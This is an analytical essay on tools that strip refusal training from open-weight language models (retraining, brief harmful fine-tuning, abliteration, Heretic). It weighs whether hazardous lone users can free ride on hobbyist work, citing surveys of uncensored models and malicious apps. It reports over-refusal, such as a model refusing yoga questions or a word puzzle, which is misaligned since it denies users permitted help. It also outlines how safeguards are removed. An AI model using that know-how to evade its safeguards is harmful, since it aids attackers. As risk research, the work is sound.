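# General-purpose refusal-removal tools and the rare user with hazardous aims

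## Open-weight models, refusals and the tools that remove them

Refusal removal is any change to a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, meant to stop the model from refusing requests. Developers train most chat models to refuse requests that look harmful. When a developer publishes such a model for anyone to download, other people can undo that part of the training and share the result, called an uncensored model. Most hobbyists who do this have harmless reasons, such as writing violent fiction, keeping their conversations off a company's servers, or avoiding lectures from a model they run on their own computer.

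The same tools are available to the rare person who wants a model's help to cause serious harm, such as a major cyberattack or a biological attack. Such a person might once have needed a community devoted to a dangerous capability, whose members shared the work of making a model useful for it. Hobbyists may have unintentionally made that community unnecessary. Whether they have depends first on what the tools change inside a model and why a tool made for novelists also affects requests unrelated to fiction.

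### Weights and who holds them

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers, usually billions, called weights or parameters, which the program uses to predict the next piece of a text. The American broadcaster NPR, in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. All of the model's abilities and habits come from the values of these numbers, including its grammar, its knowledge of chemistry, its polite tone and its tendency to refuse, and the file doesn't mark any block of them as the safety part.

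The companies that run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep the weights on their own machines, and users send messages and receive text back. This lets the companies add other protections around the model, such as a filter for incoming messages, another for the answers, and staff who look for abuse and close accounts.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. OpenAI, Alibaba and the Chinese company DeepSeek have all published some. A person can run a small one on a laptop with no internet connection, where the developer cannot see the questions, cut off access or recall the copy. The download leaves out any filters the company runs on its own service but includes the effects of refusal training, which are stored in the weights. Removal tools therefore target the weights. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, reports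 that the techniques it surveyed target refusal behaviour in the weights and leave external filters alone.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers train a model in two broad stages. They first train it to predict an enormous amount of text, which gives it nearly all its knowledge. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and has no settled policy about what to refuse. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of material.

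Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, name the two most common techniques of this second stage. Instruction tuning trains the model on example conversations with suitable replies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's judgments of the model's answers to push it towards the kind they prefer. Some of the examples pair a harmful request with a refusal, and the model learns when to refuse and how to word it if it sees enough of them.

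Many early open-weight models learned to refuse from ChatGPT. Eric Hartford, who made some of the first widely used uncensored models, explains in *Uncensored Models* that hobbyists and small teams built their example conversations by querying ChatGPT. These conversations included some of ChatGPT's refusals, which the new models learned to imitate, down to the phrasing.

A model acquires knowledge mostly in the first stage and refusals mostly in the second, so refusal training teaches it to withhold what it has already learned, not to forget it. The developer produced the refusals by adjusting the model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can adjust them again.

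### Three ways to take refusals out

In the method Hartford describes, a hobbyist takes the conversations used to teach a model to converse, deletes those in which the assistant refuses or hedges, and trains a base model on the rest exactly as the original makers did. The new model learns to be helpful from examples that contain no refusals. This took about a day on rented data-centre hardware. Hartford also deleted answers that looked biased, and a commenter asked how anyone could identify those without introducing their own bias. Refusals are easier to find because they tend to use the same few phrases whatever the subject.

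Retraining can also be very brief. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two finished chat models, Meta's Llama-2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on between ten and a hundred examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions in eleven categories drawn from the two companies' lists of prohibited uses, and had GPT-4 grade the replies for harm. Harm scores rose across the categories. The developers had used thousands or even millions of examples in safety training, and a hundred or fewer largely undid it. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples was enough, and cost less than 20 cents.

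Qi and colleagues altered GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was not an open-weight model, through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, so the weakness is not limited to open-weight models. A company that sells such a service can inspect what customers upload and withdraw the altered model afterwards, but the developer of an open-weight model can do neither. Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless material weakened refusals to a lesser extent, so some people remove part of a model's safety training without trying to.

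The third method involves no retraining. It uses a finding from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). While a model processes a request, its internal state is a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. This state can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in that space. Arditi and colleagues gave 13 open-weight chat models a mixed set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averaged the internal states for each set, and took the difference between the two averages. This difference gave a direction that turned out to control refusal.

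Erasing the direction from the internal state at every step of the computation mostly stopped the models from refusing a separate set of 100 harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model refused to describe the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The models ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters and came from several companies that had trained them in different ways, so the result was not limited to one product.

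Erasing a direction while the model runs is awkward for everyday use, but Arditi and colleagues showed that a single permanent edit to the weights has the same effect, leaving the model unable to express the direction. Hobbyists call this abliteration. It requires example requests but no examples of harmful answers, and the team put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under five dollars. The edited models scored about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge, science questions and school arithmetic. They did consistently worse on a test of whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models learn to refuse.

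### What later work has changed

Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and said they did not know what the direction represented, which might be refusal or something like danger. Later researchers have found both points to be more complicated.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found several directions that work independently of one another, and regions of the model's activation space in which every direction controls refusal. The single-direction account is therefore too simple, but a developer who hopes to protect every direction that controls refusal has many to protect.

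The evidence now suggests that the direction represents refusal rather than danger. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who extracted separate directions for harmfulness and refusal and showed that the two operate separately. A model can still represent a request as harmful after a user has got it to answer. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports the same separation in newer models. In OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, the two directions have a similarity of 0.16, on a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 means that they coincide. Abliteration therefore probably leaves the model's recognition of harm largely intact but stops it from affecting the reply.

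The edit also has more side effects than the early tests suggested. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compares original and abliterated versions of two recent open-weight models on a forecasting task. The abliterated versions bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in one family and 7.4 in the other. Their justifications were longer and used fewer words of uncertainty. Expressed confidence fell in one family and rose in the other. Users may not notice that the model's advice has changed somewhat.

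Removing a model's refusals now takes little skill. According to 10a Labs, uncensoring a model before November 2025 required some programming and a working knowledge of the model's internals. Then Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free program that automates abliteration, and the number of new uncensored models climbed steeply. NPR reports that a run can take as little as a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the work used to require a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory and can now be done on a $400 laptop. People who only wanted to use an uncensored model could already download one that somebody else had made, but when a new open-weight model comes out, they no longer have to wait for an expert to uncensor it.

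### Why the tools do not stay with one subject

All three methods act on a model's general tendency to refuse rather than on particular topics. A tool of this kind therefore removes refusals on all subjects, even if its designers had no hazardous subject in mind. The argument about lone users depends on this.

A crime novelist might want the open-weight model on her laptop to write a kidnapper's telephone call to the victim's family, in the kidnapper's voice, but find that the model keeps refusing or makes him apologise. If she runs an abliteration tool, it compares the model's internal states on requests that the model refuses with those on requests that it accepts. None of these requests has anything to do with her book. The tool then edits the model's weights, and the model writes the call.

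The same edited model will also respond to requests for help with breaking into a hospital's network or with a dangerous pathogen. The novelist never makes such requests and may never learn that the model would answer them. If she uploads the file for other writers, a stranger who wants that help can download it too. Her edit removed refusals without adding any information about networks or pathogens, and the model's answers may be wrong or useless.

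She could have wanted something narrower, a model that would write kidnapper characters but keep its other refusals. That would have taken more work, because she would have had to specify which refusals to keep and then check that they had survived. The evidence suggests that they often would not have. After Qi and colleagues retrained models on a few harmful examples, the models also complied with kinds of harmful requests that were not in those examples.

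The most direct test comes from Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. They sorted refusals into eleven sets, among them hate speech, help with crime, professional advice, questions too vague to answer and tasks beyond the model's abilities, and computed a direction for each. The directions differed considerably, but strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect: the model refused more of everything, including harmless requests. When they removed the direction for safety refusals, refusals collapsed across the test sets that dealt with harmful content, while the model still refused vague or impossible requests roughly 30 to 50% of the time. Removing one direction therefore leaves some refusals in place, but not the ones that keep harmful material from users. The study covered three models of modest size,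 and different kinds of refusal may be more separate in larger ones.

### Why hobbyists want them

The most common complaint is about refusals that protect nobody. Hartford gives an example from a collection of training conversations. A user poses a word puzzle, asking for a way to hide a short message in the last letters of a list of quotations, as a spy might, and the assistant replies that it cannot assist with espionage. Researchers call this over-refusal and have built tests to measure it, so the complaint reflects more than hobbyists' impatience.

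Hartford also points out that novels contain characters who torture and murder, that many models will not help to write them, and that erotic roleplay between a consenting adult and a computer is legal. Hartford defends curiosity too, arguing that wanting to know how a bomb works is different from building one. A model on one's own machine, Hartford argues, should answer when its owner wants it to, just as a toaster toasts when its owner wants toast. Hartford accepts that refusals are good in a popular service open to the public, but objects to them in models that people run for themselves.

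People who run a model at home keep their questions private, whether about an illness or an unpublished manuscript, and they cannot appeal to the developer when the model refuses. Security researchers need to write and study attack code in order to defend against it, so a model that refuses to discuss such code is of little use to them. In September 2026, the German technology outlet heise online reported on a start-up that sells access to models without refusals, noting that this helps security teams but also creates a new risk of misuse. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US consortium that studies terrorism, told NPR that police might use a modified model to simulate possible attacks.

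Hobbyists' most heated objection is about who decides what models may say. Hartford complains that one company's alignment reflects American popular culture and a particular politics, and he wants every group to have its own model. Academics make a similar case more calmly. A 2026 episode of the *Digdeep Podcast* from MCML, a machine-learning research centre in Munich, discusses the worry that mechanisms built to block harmful content can also serve censorship, and that whoever decides what models may say gains influence over what a society knows.

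Weidmann built Heretic to remove what he calls the "censorship" of safety training. He told the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker for *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) that doing so "turns a model into an answering machine" and nothing more. He told NPR that AI is like a search engine, and that criminals use it as they use other tools. He objects that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, which he thinks creates a stifling intellectual climate. He also fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. He is working to keep Heretic available if hosting platforms take down abliterated models.

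The comparison with a search engine is the weaker part of this argument. A search engine finds existing pages, whereas a capable model can write new code and correct it when it fails. The point about power is harder to dismiss, and it holds even if the tools can do harm. But it concerns who should decide what a model refuses, and Heretic doesn't distinguish between refusals. It removes those that reflect a company's squeamishness about satire along with those that reflect its caution about pathogens, because the two are nearly the same inside the model. Andy Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

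## The argument that a lone user needs no community

How much a dangerous person can do alone depends on how much of the work other people have already done. Some of that work, such as writing a program like Heretic, is also useful to novelists and security researchers, who do it for their own reasons. Other work is useful to hardly anyone except people who want to cause harm. The argument about lone users holds that the widely useful work is now freely available and that one person can do the rest. Everyday words are too imprecise to test this, so four terms need defining first.

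### Four terms and their hard cases

A general-purpose tool removes refusals on all subjects, and its makers did not build it for a hazardous one. Heretic clearly fits this definition. It is harder to classify a model that Hugging Face, a popular site for publishing models, took down in 2026. Stokel-Walker reported that its uploader had marketed it for cyberattacks, and that plenty of other uncensored models stayed up. If the uploader only removed the refusals and wrote a menacing description, the model had the same abilities as those that stayed up, and only its description was hazardous. It makes more sense to classify a model by the work that went into it than by its description, although a description can still attract people with hazardous aims.

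Hazard-specific work is the data, training, testing or know-how that one dangerous capability requires and that few other people want. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, draw a similar line between changes that remove a model's safeguards and changes that add harmful capabilities. The definition is harder to apply in computer security because, as they point out, the skills of attack and defence are closely intertwined. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, mention Metasploit, a free program for testing a network's defences that attackers can use too. A collection of software flaws is dangerous, but it does not count as hazard-specific because thousands of defenders want it and will help to maintain it. A lone attacker has less to do unaided in a field where defenders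 need nearly everything that attackers need.

A dedicated community is a group that shares work aimed at a hazardous capability. Criminal businesses are hard to classify under this definition. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, studied uncensored models because cybercriminals increasingly run malicious services on them. A customer of such a service doesn't belong to a group or swap files. But if the operator has done hazard-specific work, the customer relies on it as much as a group member would, so the operator and customers together count as a dedicated community here. If the operator has only put a web page in front of an uncensored model, the customer could have done without the service.

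A hazardous user is a person who wants a model's help to cause serious harm. The definition depends on the person's aim, which neither the tool nor the model can observe. Police officers who simulate a terrorist attack may type the same requests as a terrorist, but they are not hazardous users. Hazardous users' aims range from extorting a ransom to killing as many people as possible.

### What a group can give its members

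The economist Eric von Hippel studies people who modify products for their own use, including surgeons, librarians, windsurfers and programmers. These people often form communities, which, according to his *Democratizing Innovation* (2005), give members places to store and find one another's work, tools for developing and testing it, answers to questions, and a sense of belonging. A community devoted to a hazardous capability could similarly supply tools, data, testing, teaching, distribution and encouragement.

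Copying replaces some of these better than others. Tools and data are files that a person can download without ever speaking to whoever made them, and a public hosting site handles distribution. Copying also replaces part of the testing, because when users find a fault and the maker repairs it, the next download includes the repair. Von Hippel cites the programmer Eric Raymond's maxim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that when many people run a program in slightly different conditions, somebody is bound to find any given fault easy to diagnose. A popular removal tool has many such users, while a model trained for one kind of attack has few, and they have reason to keep quiet about its faults.

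Teaching depends more on live contact, since a beginner who is stuck needs an answer to a particular question. In large communities such answers are easy to get. When von Hippel and a colleague surveyed people who answered questions on help sites for Apache, a program that runs websites, most of the occasional helpers thought many others could have given the same answer. A small secret group may have one person who knows the answer, or nobody. Encouragement is even harder to get from downloaded material, though propagandists try to provide it. Someone planning an attack may need other people to tell them that it is justified and to keep them from giving up.

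### Why harmless users keep the tools going

A free rider uses a shared good without helping to make or pay for it. Free riders can ruin a shared good when each extra user wears it out or takes up room. Software doesn't have this problem, because an extra copy costs the maker nothing and leaves just as much for everyone else. A stranger can download a refusal-removal tool, and the maker never has to find out why.

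Free revealing may explain why anyone makes the tool. Von Hippel uses the term for giving up all rights in something one has made and letting anyone have it, and he found that people who improve things for their own use do this very often. The usual economic theory of public goods, meaning goods that nobody can be kept from using, predicts instead that people will wait for others to do the work. An early example of free revealing is the high-pressure steam engine that the engineer Richard Trevithick developed in 1812 for draining mines. He let everyone use the design instead of patenting it. It became the standard engine in Cornwall, and other engineers improved it and published their improvements in a monthly journal.

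Von Hippel and Georg von Krogh attribute this to rewards that only contributors receive. Contributors get a tool that suits their own needs, enjoy the work, learn from it, gain a reputation among their peers, and receive corrections from others. Free riders take none of this away, so open-source projects, whose code anyone may copy and change, make no effort to keep them out. Heretic's developer would have the same reasons to maintain the program if no dangerous person had ever downloaded it. Such a tool therefore doesn't need support from dangerous users, who are far too few to sustain it.

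Von Hippel adds that an innovation often suits a free rider less well than it suits its maker. A windsurfer who builds a board for her own style of jumping may give the design away, but it won't suit other people's jumps as well. Refusal removal is unusual because, as the evidence on refusal directions suggests, a tool built for fiction weakens refusals on harmful subjects in general, so a free rider with quite different aims still gets most of the benefit.

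Hazard-specific work attracts much weaker support. In a study of librarians who had modified their search software, von Hippel and two colleagues found that users had freely shared 56% of their modifications. Those who kept the rest to themselves said they had no convenient place to share the work or that it was too specialised to interest anyone, not that they wanted to keep it secret. Somebody who has trained a model for one kind of attack has the same problems and some worse ones. They cannot sign their name to it, so they gain little reputation, and publishing it may lead the police to them.

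Even so, hazard-specific work can leak. Von Hippel argues that when several people hold similar secrets, the one with the least to lose from publishing decides for all of them whether the information stays secret. He cites a survey of 100 American firms, which found that details of a new product or process generally reached rivals within about a year. In a group with hazardous aims, one member who is careless or wants the results public can expose them, however careful the others are. Once leaked, the work is as easy to copy as the general-purpose tool.

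### The people who might take the ride

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a statistical reason to expect that somebody would misuse a sufficiently destructive technology in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He argues that any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, whether from hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or a wish to see what would happen, so a large enough population will contain people who do. He calls those who would act in ways that destroy civilisation, even at great personal sacrifice, the "apocalyptic residual". He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and cannot be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He bases this figure on judgement rather than a survey, and he is writing about dangerous inventions in general.

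Most hazardous users would not belong to this residual. A criminal who shuts down a hospital's computers for a ransom wants a functioning economy to spend it in, and the threat of prison may deter him. But Bostrom's reasoning applies to both kinds of people. Harm follows when someone with the motive is also one of what he calls empowered actors, who have the means. Removal tools do not change anyone's motives, so if they matter, it is because they add people to the empowered group.

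Bostrom also shows why the difference between one person and a small team matters more for some hazards than for others. He imagines a world in which five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Some cities might be lost, but most would probably survive. If the same five people could instead make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because one successful team would be enough. The need for a team therefore offers protection when each attack does limited damage, because the total harm then depends on the number of attackers. It offers very little protection against the most extreme harms, since groups such as al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo have already sought nuclear and biological weapons.

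Milan Ćirković, replying to Bostrom, proposes using deradicalisation to reduce the number of people who want to do such things. Bostrom had estimated that halving this residual might lower the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows even roughly how many attackers a catastrophe would require. A figure of that size follows if the number required is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, and so on). A residual of 8,000 people covers 3.9 of these ranges, and halving it removes 0.3 of a range, or about 8% of the risk. If this is right, what such people can do matters more than exactly how many there are.

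### The argument in four premises

The argument about lone users can now be written out:

1. Other people supply the tools that remove refusals, and a hazardous user can have them without helping to make them.
2. The tools work on hazardous requests as well as on harmless ones.
3. The model, once it complies, has the ability to give help that makes a real difference.
4. The user needs nothing more that only a group can give.

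From these it follows that a hazardous user can do without a dedicated community.

This four-step argument is a reconstruction. Several authors have stated parts of it, but none appears to have published the whole. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of research on AI risks, comes closest. It notes that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models, but that highly motivated malicious actors are a concern. Premise 1 goes further, because it implies that a person no longer needs much skill if others have put theirs into a free program. George Kurtz, chief executive of CrowdStrike, went further still at a conference in Barcelona in November 2026. Stokel-Walker quotes him as saying that frontier capability is now available to anyone, "regardless of intent". CrowdStrike sells protection against cyberattacks, so Kurtz has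 an interest in the claim. His claim also covers only premises 1 to 3, not premise 4, since people with a capable model may still lack other things they need.

The premises can fail separately. If premise 2 is false, the edited model still refuses the hazardous requests, and the user must find another way to make it comply. If premise 3 is false, the model complies but gives poor answers. For example, a developer might have left the hazardous material out of the training data, and removing refusals does not add knowledge the model never learned. Somebody would then have to train the model on that material, which is hazard-specific work, so the argument for needing a dedicated community would apply again. Premise 4 can fail even with an excellent model if the plan requires laboratory skill, restricted materials or an accomplice.

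All four also have to hold for the same hazard, the same model and the same person. Finding that one uncensored model complies with requests about pathogens while a different one is good at writing attack code does not prove the argument. The conclusion is only that a person can do without a community, and a community could still make success much more likely.

### A worked example with invented figures

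A calculation with invented figures shows how the free ride and the hazard-specific work interact. Suppose that a removal tool takes 2,000 hours to build and 5 hours to learn and reuse. Suppose also that there are ten hazardous users, each of whom can spend 40 hours on a plan before losing interest, running out of money or attracting attention.

Together the ten have 400 hours, too few to build a tool that takes 2,000. Four hundred hobbyists could build it by giving five hours each, and once they publish it, the ten can use it too. If each of the ten spends five hours on the tool and they can divide the rest of the work, they have 350 hours left for the hazard-specific part. The outcome then depends on how much of that work remains.

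| Hazard-specific work | One person, with 40 hours | Ten people, with 400 hours | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | needs 25 | need 70 | One person is enough |
| 200 hours | needs 205 | need 250 | Only the group manages |
| 1,000 hours | needs 1,005 | need 1,050 | Nobody manages |

In general, one person succeeds if the hazard-specific work takes no more than 35 hours, and the group succeeds if it takes no more than 350. The argument about lone users is therefore correct if the work takes 20 hours, but if it takes 1,000, the tool makes no difference because even the group could not finish the work.

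In the middle case, a dedicated community would have been useless to these ten people before the hobbyists published their tool, because even their pooled time fell far short. With the tool, forming a community becomes worthwhile. Free tools can therefore make small dangerous groups more effective without making any lone user dangerous. With these figures, they do so over a much wider range of hazards, from 35 to 350 hours. Real hazards may not be spread evenly over that range, so the example can't be used to estimate how common each outcome is.

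It also overstates what groups can do in some respects. Ten people can share out a search through data, but they can't learn a subject ten times as fast by each reading a tenth of the textbook. Some tasks need a skill that no number of untrained hours will replace. Larger groups quarrel, and they give the police more people to overhear or recruit as informants. But a group's results may remain useful after it disbands. If the ten finish their 200 hours of work and one of them publishes the result in a form that takes 10 hours to reuse, an eleventh person needs only 15 hours in all and can act alone. That lone user free rides on the work of both the hobbyists and a dedicated community that may no longer exist.

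### Compared with what

The example assumes that without the free tool, the ten users would have had to build it themselves. They might have had an easier way to get the same help, in which case the tool would deserve less of the blame. Kapoor and colleagues made this comparison central to the debate about open-weight models. They define marginal risk as the extent to which such models add to the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or existing technologies, such as web search, already allow.

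The test by Kapoor and colleagues has six steps. An analyst first identifies the threat and the people behind it, including their resources, because an individual hacker and a state work differently. The analyst then describes the risk that exists without open-weight models, the defences already in place against it, and the evidence that the models add to it. The last two steps are to assess how easily defenders could respond to the added risk and to state what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. One study had reported that open-weight models can give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but they reply that the same information is on the internet.

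They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people but low for automated searches for software flaws, where they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open-weight models. These findings date from February 2024 and provide little evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026. They expected the nature of the risk to change as models and defences did. Their method remains more useful than their findings, although it covers only known kinds of threat and offers no way to weigh a model's benefits against its risks.

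The removal tools are better judged against a world in which the same open-weight models exist but nobody has published a convenient way to uncensor them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open-weight models would leave the underlying weakness untouched, because closed models that customers can fine-tune share it. This is a fair warning against treating closed models as safe by default, which Kapoor and colleagues also give, but it concerns whether companies should publish weights.

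Even in that world, a determined person could still retrain a model briefly, as Qi and colleagues did. If, in the invented example, this took a hazardous user 15 hours instead of the tool's 5, none of the three outcomes in the table would change. The lone user with 20 hours of hazard-specific work would need 35 hours and the group with 200 would need 350, and both would still succeed. The 1,000-hour project would still be out of reach. For a person working alone, the free tool would determine whether they succeeded only if the hazard-specific work took between 25 and 35 hours.

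But for someone who cannot program, the alternative might take 60 hours, more than that person has. They would then get help from the model only by using the free tool. The tool's marginal risk can therefore be close to zero for a skilled attacker but substantial for an unskilled one who can do the rest of the work.

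## Who makes, spreads and reuses the tools

The first premise is that other people supply the tools that remove refusals, and a user with hazardous aims can get them without helping to make them. Most of the evidence comes from two public websites. Hobbyists publish uncensored models on Hugging Face, and on GitHub, a popular code-sharing site, programmers publish software that uses those models. The sites' records are a fairly good guide to who does this work but offer much less information about who benefits.

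### Makers and repackagers

10a Labs published the most detailed survey in September 2026. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that suggest a model without refusals, some in Chinese or Japanese, and reviewed everything 15 prolific makers had uploaded there. They found 17,727 candidates and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them. GPT-5 rejected 30% as irrelevant. The rest, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, were 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 blends of several models and 178 malicious datasets.

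In this survey, an original is a model from which somebody has deliberately removed the refusals. A repackaged copy is the same model in a format that suits home computers, usually with its billions of numbers rounded off so that the file is smaller and needs less memory. Repackagers don't remove any refusals themselves, but they help beginners a lot, because the original may be too big for any machine a beginner owns.

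The people who make uncensored models are mostly different from those who repackage them. At least 1,055 accounts made originals, and 61% of those published only one. At least 1,011 accounts repackaged models, but only 24% of the makers did so. The repackagers take models from the makers' public pages, and 10a Labs saw no explicit coordination between the two groups. Three accounts made 52% of all the copies. The largest, which calls itself a team, takes requests from the public on a page with about 3,000 discussions. Another of the three has converted more than 26,000 models of every kind. Uncensored ones are a small part of its output, so its owner spreads them without any special interest in them.

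If a novelist uploads an uncensored model, strangers may therefore repackage it to make it easier to use. They repackaged each original 2.4 times on average, and far more often if its maker was well known. They made about 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 originals.

### What changed when Heretic appeared

Makers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Weidmann released Heretic, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. 10a Labs found no Heretic models from October 2025 and 132 from November, more than half of that month's originals. The number of makers rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055. Just under half of Heretic's users stopped after one model, compared with 69 to 75% of the people who used retraining.

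Heretic may not explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in the first quarter of 2026. If that share held for the whole period after its release, other methods produced about 155 models a month, well above the earlier monthly total of 89. Some of those 155 may be unlabelled Heretic models, since 21% of all originals have no indication of the method and another 17% are described as abliterated without a named tool. The steady supply of new open-weight models for hobbyists to work on may also have contributed to the increase.

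The monthly total matters less than it might seem, because a user with hazardous aims needs only one working copy of one capable model, and could probably have found one when makers were publishing 89 a month. More makers help such a user mainly by making it more likely that someone will uncensor each new model well and soon after its release.

### Malicious programs on borrowed models

These figures show that the supply exists, but free riding also requires someone to use it for a purpose its makers didn't intend. 10a Labs looked for such people on GitHub. From 44,705 candidates, it identified 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing programs another 16%. The rest included erotic role-play, fiction and coding help.

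10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. It called all the others ambiguous because they could serve either good or bad purposes, so even a program that summarises documents counts as ambiguous at best. The 411 are not all attack tools, because the malicious class includes programs whose content merely exploits the absence of safeguards, as well as programs for hacking, fraud and writing malware.

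The survey describes one developer who maintains two tools, one for hacking and one for generating malware, both running on the same uncensored model, which someone else made. More than 200 GitHub users have bookmarked the hacking tool. According to 10a Labs, 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators follow the same pattern of ordinary programs built on reused models. Their developers wrote instructions for the model, connected it to other software and designed a user interface, but did not change the model further.

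This is the most direct evidence of free riding so far. The people who wrote the malicious programs used the models as they found them, and did not need to know the people who had removed the refusals. If developers with malicious aims also had to retrain these models on attack material to make them usable, the survey would probably have found signs of that. The developers of the programs it describes apparently saw no need to retrain them.

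The findings from 10a Labs are weaker evidence about what free riders can achieve. 10a Labs did not test whether the programs work, and somebody who publishes a malware generator under a menacing name may mostly want attention. The instructions and connections also required a small amount of hazard-specific work, which their developers gave away, so the next user can take it for free as well. Von Hippel's findings suggest that people seldom share work of such narrow interest, but security may be an exception because defenders want similar programs and a developer can describe an attack tool as a training aid.

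Easy access to ready-made uncensored models mattered more to the applications' developers than an easy way to make such models. Developers published about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, months before Heretic existed. 10a Labs connects this growth with Ollama, a free program that downloads models from its own catalogue and runs them on the user's computer. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while 14% mention a direct download from Hugging Face. One older family of uncensored models powers 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama's catalogue offers it by default.

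The survey has serious limits. One AI classifier did the sorting in a single pass, and nobody checked its decisions against human judgements, so its error rate is unknown. GitHub shows at most 1,000 results per search, which cut short the lists for common Chinese and Japanese terms. The researchers also looked only at public pages on two sites, where a private group that trains its own attack models would not appear. The survey can therefore show that some people with malicious aims reuse general-purpose models, but not what proportion of them do. It also cannot show that private groups have become rarer.

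### Inside the criminal forums

Lin and colleagues looked in some of the places that the later survey left out. They searched seven directories of AI services, examined 188 web applications and found that 52 of them ran on uncensored models. These offered, among other things, erotic role-play, uncensored chat, and help with hacking and malicious code. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. The services breached the licences of at least a quarter of the open-weight models they used. A maker who publishes a model on condition that nobody sells access to it may have no practical way to enforce that condition.

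They also read three underground forums and found 32 listings about uncensored models, mostly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members gave newcomers detailed instructions and scripts for building cheap substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT, two chatbots that criminals had sold to other criminals.

This evidence supports the first premise but poses a problem for the argument as a whole. The forum members relied on models that others had made for general use, and newcomers no longer had to buy a specialised product. But the newcomers also got lessons from a group with criminal aims, which is one of the things a dedicated community provides. Someone who can follow the public instructions for an uncensored model might not need those lessons, though the existence of the forums suggests that many would-be criminals still want them or at least find them convenient.

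NPR reports a smaller case of the same kind, which the security company Alice provided. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted to make scam calls asked how to get round a model's safeguards, and another user recommended Heretic. The answer required no expertise, and a search engine could have supplied it. According to the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit cited by NPR, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building in the United States. The claim shows that people in such circles have heard of these models, but not that this person got useful answers or even asked for them.

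### Why the counts cannot reveal intent

Several organisations have counted uncensored models, and their totals do not agree. Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 in August 2025, using a method other than keyword search. On many Hugging Face pages, makers write little about whether a model refuses requests, but they often name its parent model and the data they used. The researchers mapped these relations in a network of 17,104 models, labelled about 1,200 of them as uncensored, and trained a program to infer the status of the others. A model fine-tuned from an uncensored parent on harmful data, for example, is probably uncensored too. They then tested 84 models chosen at random from the resulting list and found that all were uncensored, so the share of mistakes in the full list is probably below 4%.

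But "uncensored" in that study meant any model without proper safeguards, including those that never had any. The most popular entry, with over 19 million downloads, is an ordinary base model from the French company Mistral, which had not trained it to refuse, so there were no refusals to remove. The total also includes compressed copies and blends. The later survey's 12,360 items are close to this total, but the two studies counted different things over different periods, so the similarity doesn't confirm either figure.

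The other counts are rougher. NCITE (2026), the terrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska where Samuel Hunter works, reports none in 2023 and more than 5,000 in September 2026. It counts only abliterated models, and researchers had not yet published the method in 2023. NPR put the number on Hugging Face above 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, and Stokel-Walker gives more than 6,500 for July, including models labelled "uncensored" or "heretic". The apparent fall by September probably reflects different ways of counting.

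| Source | What the figure covers | Date or period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Models without safeguards, including base models, copies and blends | August 2025 | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | Originals with deliberately removed refusals | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Repackaged copies of such models | January 2024 to March 2026 | 8,164 |
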